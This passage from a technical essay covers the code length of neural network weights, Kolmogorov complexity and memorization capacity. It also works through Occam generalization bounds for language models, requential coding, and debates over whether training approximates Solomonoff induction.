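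Other experiments have measured capacities below 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight in similar experiments with random labels and another family of transformers. At 0.78 bits per weight, a code with 16-bit weights could be about 20 times too long. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at most 2.00 bits per weight for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. For an adapter, the interpreter has to contain the fixed model, so the figure limits only the slack in the adapter's own code.

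### Why the limit doesn't apply to models trained on text

Capacity is the amount of random information a network can store, and a network trained on non-random data may store very little. For example, Shaw and colleagues trained a transformer on parity, and a 160-bit program reproduces its answers on the training strings, however many random bits the same architecture could have memorized. For a network like this, the ratio L(w)/K(f) can be in the thousands or higher.

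The proof fails for structured data because it needs a lower bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity. If a dataset X takes C bits to encode with the network's predictions, then K(f) ≥ K(X) − C − c. When X is random, K(X) is almost certainly about as large as the number of bits in X. For text, we only have upper bounds on K(X), from compressors and other language models. The true value could be so much lower that the lower bound on K(f) is zero or negative. A model that compresses text well may therefore have stored a lot of information, or it may have found a short rule that generates much of the text.

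Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. They measured how many fewer bits a model needs to encode its training data than a larger reference model trained on much more text. This separates information the model has memorized about particular passages from general patterns of language. The memorized part grows with the dataset at first, then shrinks as the model begins to generalize. But the result is a difference between two estimated code lengths, each of which may be too high, so it is not a lower bound on K(f).

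Large models are also trained on far more data than they could memorize. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity would be 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is about one two-thousandth of the text. So the model can't have stored most of the text word for word. But this doesn't show that the model has filled its capacity with information that has no shorter description.

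Some of what a text model memorizes may be random, such as passwords and encryption keys that appear in its training data. If a model can reproduce 10,000 random 256-bit keys when given the surrounding text, K(f) is almost certainly at least about 2.6 million bits. If the model has 8 billion weights and a code of 128 billion bits, the code could still be up to about 50,000 times as long as K(f).

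A trained model can also be described by its training program, data and random seed, which together determine the weights if the arithmetic is reproducible. With 7 terabytes of text, this description would be hundreds of times longer than the weights. *Requential Coding* (2026) avoids most of this length by using a second model, the student, which learns from a teacher. The code describes training on data that the models generate themselves, and its length does not depend on the number of weights or on how much information the original data contain.

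*Requential Coding* reports much shorter codes than earlier methods achieved, with an advantage that grows with model size. The decoder recovers the student exactly by repeating its training, so the code length is a valid upper bound on K(f) for the student's function. The bound does not apply to the teacher's function, which the student only approximates. Producing the code can take time exponential in the KL divergence, so for now the method is mainly useful for calculating code lengths. For students with such short codes, the ordinary weight code exceeds K(f) by many more bits per weight than lossless coders such as DFloat11 can remove.

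## What a measured code length allows one to conclude

A short weight code limits both K(f) and how much worse a network can do on new examples than on its training examples. The second limit holds even if some simple functions have long weight codes. Code lengths alone aren't enough to compare the complexity of two networks' functions or to show that training tends to produce simple functions.

### A guarantee for new examples

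Suppose someone draws m examples independently from one source and trains a network on them. The training error is the share of these examples that the network gets wrong, and the test error is its expected error rate on new examples from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weight setting w satisfies the Occam bound:

test error ≤ training error + √((L(w) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

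The proof has three steps:

1. Take a single weight setting, chosen before anyone sees the examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, its test error exceeds its training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2mt²).
2. Allow each setting w a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L(w)). Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to this and solving for t gives the square root in the bound.
3. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−L(w)) add up to at most 1. The probability that the bound fails for any setting at all is therefore at most δ.

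The bound covers all settings at once, so it also covers the one that training picks. For m = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, it adds the following to the training error:

| Code length (bits) | Added to the training error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.076 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 |
| 50,000 | 0.54 |
| 173,000 | 1.00 |
| 16 million | 9.6 |

No error rate can exceed 1, so above about 173,000 bits the bound gives no information.

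The interpreter's length doesn't appear in the formula, but the code and its interpreter must be fixed before anyone sees the examples. Otherwise, one could assign the trained network a one-bit codeword and claim an excellent guarantee. The interpreter may contain a large base model if the m examples were not used to train it. A short code for an adapter can then give a useful guarantee for the new task, though not for the base model's original training.

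The code also has to be decodable. One common estimate of the information in a model takes the number of bits needed to encode the data during training and subtracts the number needed to encode the same data with the final model. As *Requential Coding* points out, no decoder can recover the model from that many bits, so the estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

If the training error is zero, a similar proof gives a test error of at most (L(w) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. For a code of 10,000 bits, this bound is 0.12 instead of 0.24. Pinon and colleagues study a learner that picks the shortest code that fits every example. They show that for some learning problems a guarantee of this kind is the best possible up to a constant factor, both for universal machines and for circuits.

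Their guarantee holds before training, and it depends on L\*(f) for the function f that the learner is supposed to find. A short program for f isn't enough, because the shortest weight code for f may be far longer, as it is for g₂₀. A forecast based on K(f) therefore needs the converse bound, which limits L\*(f) in terms of K(f). After training, we can measure L(w).

### From image classifiers to language models

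*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces how researchers applied this idea to large networks. Zhou and colleagues (2019) argued that a network should generalize well if one can shorten its code, by training fewer weights or rounding them, without making the network less accurate. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) used a universal prior, which puts the Kolmogorov complexity of the compressed model into the generalization bound. Nobody can compute that complexity, but any upper bound on it can replace it, because a larger value weakens the guarantee but leaves it valid.

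Lotfi and colleagues got short codes by training networks in a small subspace, where a few numbers determine all the weights, and then quantizing those numbers. Suppose 1,000 numbers of 4 bits each determine the weights through a fixed random matrix. The code then has 4,000 bits however large the network is, and with 60,000 examples the bound adds 0.15 to the training error rate. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues combined this method with low-rank adapters. They also extended the bound from error rates to real-valued losses, which suits language models because their outputs are probabilities.

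If the compression is lossy, the guarantee covers only the compressed network. We can extend it to the original by measuring how often the two networks disagree on new inputs, without needing the correct answers for those inputs. The original's error rate is at most the compressed network's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. If the networks disagree on 2% of 10,000 new inputs, the true rate of disagreement is at most 3.2% with 95% confidence. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) has a bound with the same structure. Its square-root term depends on the number of functions in a finite class, and its additional terms account for the difference between the language model and its simpler stand-in.

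*Requential Coding* reports the tightest bounds so far for language models with billions of weights. At each training step, the student generates numbered batches of text from a shared random seed. The teacher accepts one of them, and the code records its number. If the two models assign the same probabilities to text, the teacher accepts almost any batch, and the number takes only a few bits. Otherwise it takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the models on a batch. For a divergence of 1,000 bits, the expected length is at most about 1,025 bits. The total code length for models that make the best use of a given amount of computation is close to 1 bit per weight.

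If a model trains on 20 independent examples per weight, the Occam bound adds about 0.13 with 1 bit per weight, 0.26 with 4 bits and 0.53 with 16 bits. These figures don't depend on the model's size, so larger models don't get tighter bounds if the bits per weight stay fixed and the data grow in proportion. Real bounds for language models are more complicated because neighbouring pieces of text aren't independent.

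The requential code grows more slowly than the dataset, so its bounds tighten as models get larger. They are also tighter than those from 4-bit quantization, even if quantization is assumed to cause no errors. *Requential Coding* finds that among models with the same loss, larger models have shorter codes. These lengths are calculated upper bounds on the expected code length, although the paper shows that actual lengths would stay close to them.

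### When the bound is above 100%

A bound above 100% is called vacuous. It isn't evidence that a network generalizes poorly, because the inequality limits the test error only from above. Suppose a network has a 1,000-bit code and 60,000 training examples, so the bound adds 0.076 to the training error. If we attach a million random 16-bit weights to units whose outgoing weights are zero, the function and its test error stay the same, but the bound now adds 9.6, or 960 percentage points.

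The simplest way to estimate a network's true error rate is to test it on new examples. With 10,000 examples, the true rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence, regardless of code length. Bounds from code length are therefore mainly interesting as explanations of why a network that fits its training data also does well on new data.

As an explanation, though, the Occam bound leaves out why a particular code suits the data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the problem with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19. The training examples map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Two functions that fit are

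f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9.

The functions f₁ and f₂ disagree at x = 0, where f₁ returns 0 and f₂ returns 9. One code could cover all functions of the form ax + b, and another all functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each family has 361 members, so 9 bits per function are enough in either code. f₁ has a short codeword in the first code and f₂ in the second, and the Occam bound applies equally to both codes if they are fixed in advance.

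The bound doesn't penalize the second code, though most people would call it contrived. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that other standard measures behave the same way. For example, the VC dimension of a set of yes-or-no functions doesn't change if we reverse every function's answers on any chosen set of inputs. Such measures count how many functions a learner can choose from, without favouring any particular function.

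### A shorter code for a more complex function

Suppose L(w₁) is smaller than L(w₂). It doesn't follow that the first network computes the simpler function. Here is a counterexample:

- The first network is a linear unit with 100 inputs, whose weights are 16-bit whole numbers chosen by coin tosses. Its code has 1,600 bits.
- The second is the network with a million random incoming weights that always returns 5. Its code has more than 16 million bits.

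If one input of the linear unit is 1 and the rest are 0, the output is the corresponding weight. A Python loop of about 35 characters, or 280 bits, can therefore print all 1,600 random bits by running the function on each such input. By the counting argument, and after subtracting the loop's length, the function's complexity is almost certainly at least about 1,300 bits. The second function has a program of 88 bits, although its network's code is 10,000 times as long. The same can happen within one architecture if the code uses fewer bits for zeros and one setting has many non-zero weights that don't affect the output.

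To show that f₁ is simpler than f₂, we need an upper bound on K(f₁) that is below a lower bound on K(f₂). Memorized random data can provide the lower bound. The largest transformer in the table from Morris and colleagues memorized 25.1 million bits. If those data had been truly random, the transformer's function would almost certainly be more complex than the function of any network with a 20-million-bit code, as long as the interpreter is short.

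### A code that gets shorter during training

If a network's code shrinks from 1 million to 200,000 bits during training, the final function has complexity at most 200,000 bits plus c. The Occam bound has also improved if the training error hasn't risen too much. As in the grokking experiments, the drop alone doesn't show that the function became simpler.

In experiments with artificial data, K(f) may have little room to rise during training. Suppose a script of 10,000 characters generates the data from a formula, trains the network, and takes all its random numbers from a seed. If the arithmetic is reproducible, the script can recreate the network at any step t, so K(f) is at most about 80,000 bits plus the seed and the number t, not counting the software libraries the script uses. Step 100,000 takes fewer than 30 bits to specify. If the measured code length drops from 1 million to 200,000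 bits, it therefore remains above a bound on K(f) that holds throughout training.

This also applies to grokking on modular arithmetic, where the memorizing network seems much more complicated than the generalizing one. The training script has to repeat the training run before it can compute a single output, so a limit on running time would rule it out. Time-limited complexity is probably closer to what researchers mean when they say that such a network becomes simpler, but a measured code length is only an upper bound on it too.

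We could show that K(f) has dropped by using truly random data. If a network has memorized a million coin tosses and further training on other data shortens its code to 200,000 bits, K(f) has almost certainly dropped by about 800,000 bits, minus a constant.

### Which functions random weights favour

The claim that networks prefer simple functions is about probabilities, and half of it follows from the upper bound. Suppose a simple procedure draws a network's weights at random, and P(f) is the probability that they compute f. On a finite domain and with finite precision, a program can calculate P by trying every setting. We can then build a self-delimiting code for functions that uses about −log₂ P(f) bits for f, so

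K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c,

where c covers the architecture and the sampling procedure. A function that appears once in every 1,000 draws has a complexity of at most about 10 bits plus c. Common functions must therefore be simple.

The other half, that simple functions must be common, is false. Of the 2^(2ⁿ) functions from n bits to one bit, at least one has a probability of at most 2^(−2ⁿ). A short program can find the first such function by searching, as with gₙ, so this function is both simple and extremely rare.

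Mingard and colleagues (2025) measured this preference in small networks that compute functions of bits. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) discusses their result that P(f) roughly follows 2^(−K̃(f)), where K̃ is a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression. Because K̃ measures the complexity of the function, not of the weights, their result is better evidence about functions than a weight code would be.

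Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that in wide networks, functions that a narrower network can also compute take up a disproportionately large share of the weight settings. A random search for weights that fit the data is therefore likely to find such a function. Gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random, however, and Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question what the result implies for practical training methods. They also leave open whether random search favors all short programs in the same way.

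### Short weights or a simple function

When someone claims that training finds "short programs", this could mean weights with a short code or a function with low Kolmogorov complexity.

One argument for the second reading is that performance on new examples depends only on the function. A network that stores a table of all sums modulo 113 makes the same predictions as one that calculates them. Another is that with a fixed architecture and 16 bits per weight, every setting of the weights has a code of the same length, so "short" would have no meaning without a further choice of code.

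The first reading is supported by the fact that gradient descent works on weights. Low K(f) means only that a short program for f exists, and training may have no way to reach it. Two weight settings that compute the same function can also respond differently to the same example. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b. The settings (a, b) = (1, 6) and (2, 3) both compute 6x. We train each on one example, which maps 1 to 5, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. After one step, the first setting becomes (0.4, 5.9), which computes 2.36x, and the second becomes (1.7, 2.8), which computes 4.76x.

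Both readings are reasonable, but they are different claims, because a short weight code guarantees a simple function and the converse doesn't hold. Musat's theorem connects the two readings for looped networks, but only for the best possible weights.

### Solomonoff induction as an explanation

Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method that predicts a sequence by taking a weighted average of the predictions of all programs. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), and programs that predict well gain weight as data arrive. The loss at each step is −log₂ of the probability the method gave to what happened. The method gives any sequence at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that an ℓ-bit program gives it, so its total loss is at most ℓ bits higher than the program's.

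A trained network is one of these programs, so the upper bound on its complexity is enough to show that the mixture's total loss exceeds the network's by at most L(w) + c. The DFloat11 code for Llama 3.1 8B has 90 billion bits, so the difference is less than 0.01 bits per token over 10 trillion tokens.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that any account of generalization has to start from something like Solomonoff induction. In their example with the numbers 0 to 18, about 288 quintillion functions fit the three training examples, and equally many give each possible answer at x = 0. A learner therefore needs a preference among functions that doesn't come from the data. Experience with earlier tasks can't justify the preference, because generalizing from old tasks to new ones is itself a learning problem.

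One proposal is to prefer programs that are short given everything the learner already has access to, such as software, the internet or a pretrained model's weights. This background information is called the learner's vantage point. If another predictor beats the mixture of programs weighted by this preference by 1,000 bits on some data, its code must contain about 1,000 bits of information about those data that the vantage point lacks, up to a constant. There is also a proof that no short program can reliably produce such information. The mixture may still predict badly, but no realistic alternative can do much better.

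This result applies only to the logarithmic loss. If the predictor must output 0 or 1 at each step, there is a sequence on which it is wrong every time, while one of the two constant guesses (always 0 or always 1) is right at least half the time. The mixture is also uncomputable.

Sterkenburg doubts that an ideal such as Solomonoff induction explains much about real networks. Hilary Putnam argued that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, which one can construct by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 1/2. Any method that runs on a computer therefore lacks the universality that made the ideal attractive. For any computable method, one can also choose a universal machine and finite limits for which that method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, so the claim that neural networks approximate it means little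 unless one names the machine.

He also questions whether simplicity explains anything in the theory. The mixture is reliable because it gives some weight to every program in a very large class, which remains true if we describe it without mentioning program length. He finds the results of Mingard and colleagues interesting, but as evidence that certain networks share a bias with one compression algorithm. The next step is to find out which kinds of data suit that bias.

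Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity depends on the description language. They address this with the vantage point, which can include any language the learner has access to. This answers the objection for an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, but it doesn't identify the vantage point of an untrained transformer or show how closely gradient descent follows the ideal learner. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence on neural networks as preliminary.

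The parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues suggests that the resemblance to Solomonoff induction has limits. Solomonoff induction would soon favour the short program for parity over longer explanations, whereas ordinary training produced a network that fails on many longer strings. The experiment covers only one task and one small network, but it fits Sterkenburg's view better. Ordinary training has its own inductive bias, which agrees with a preference for short programs on some tasks but not on others.
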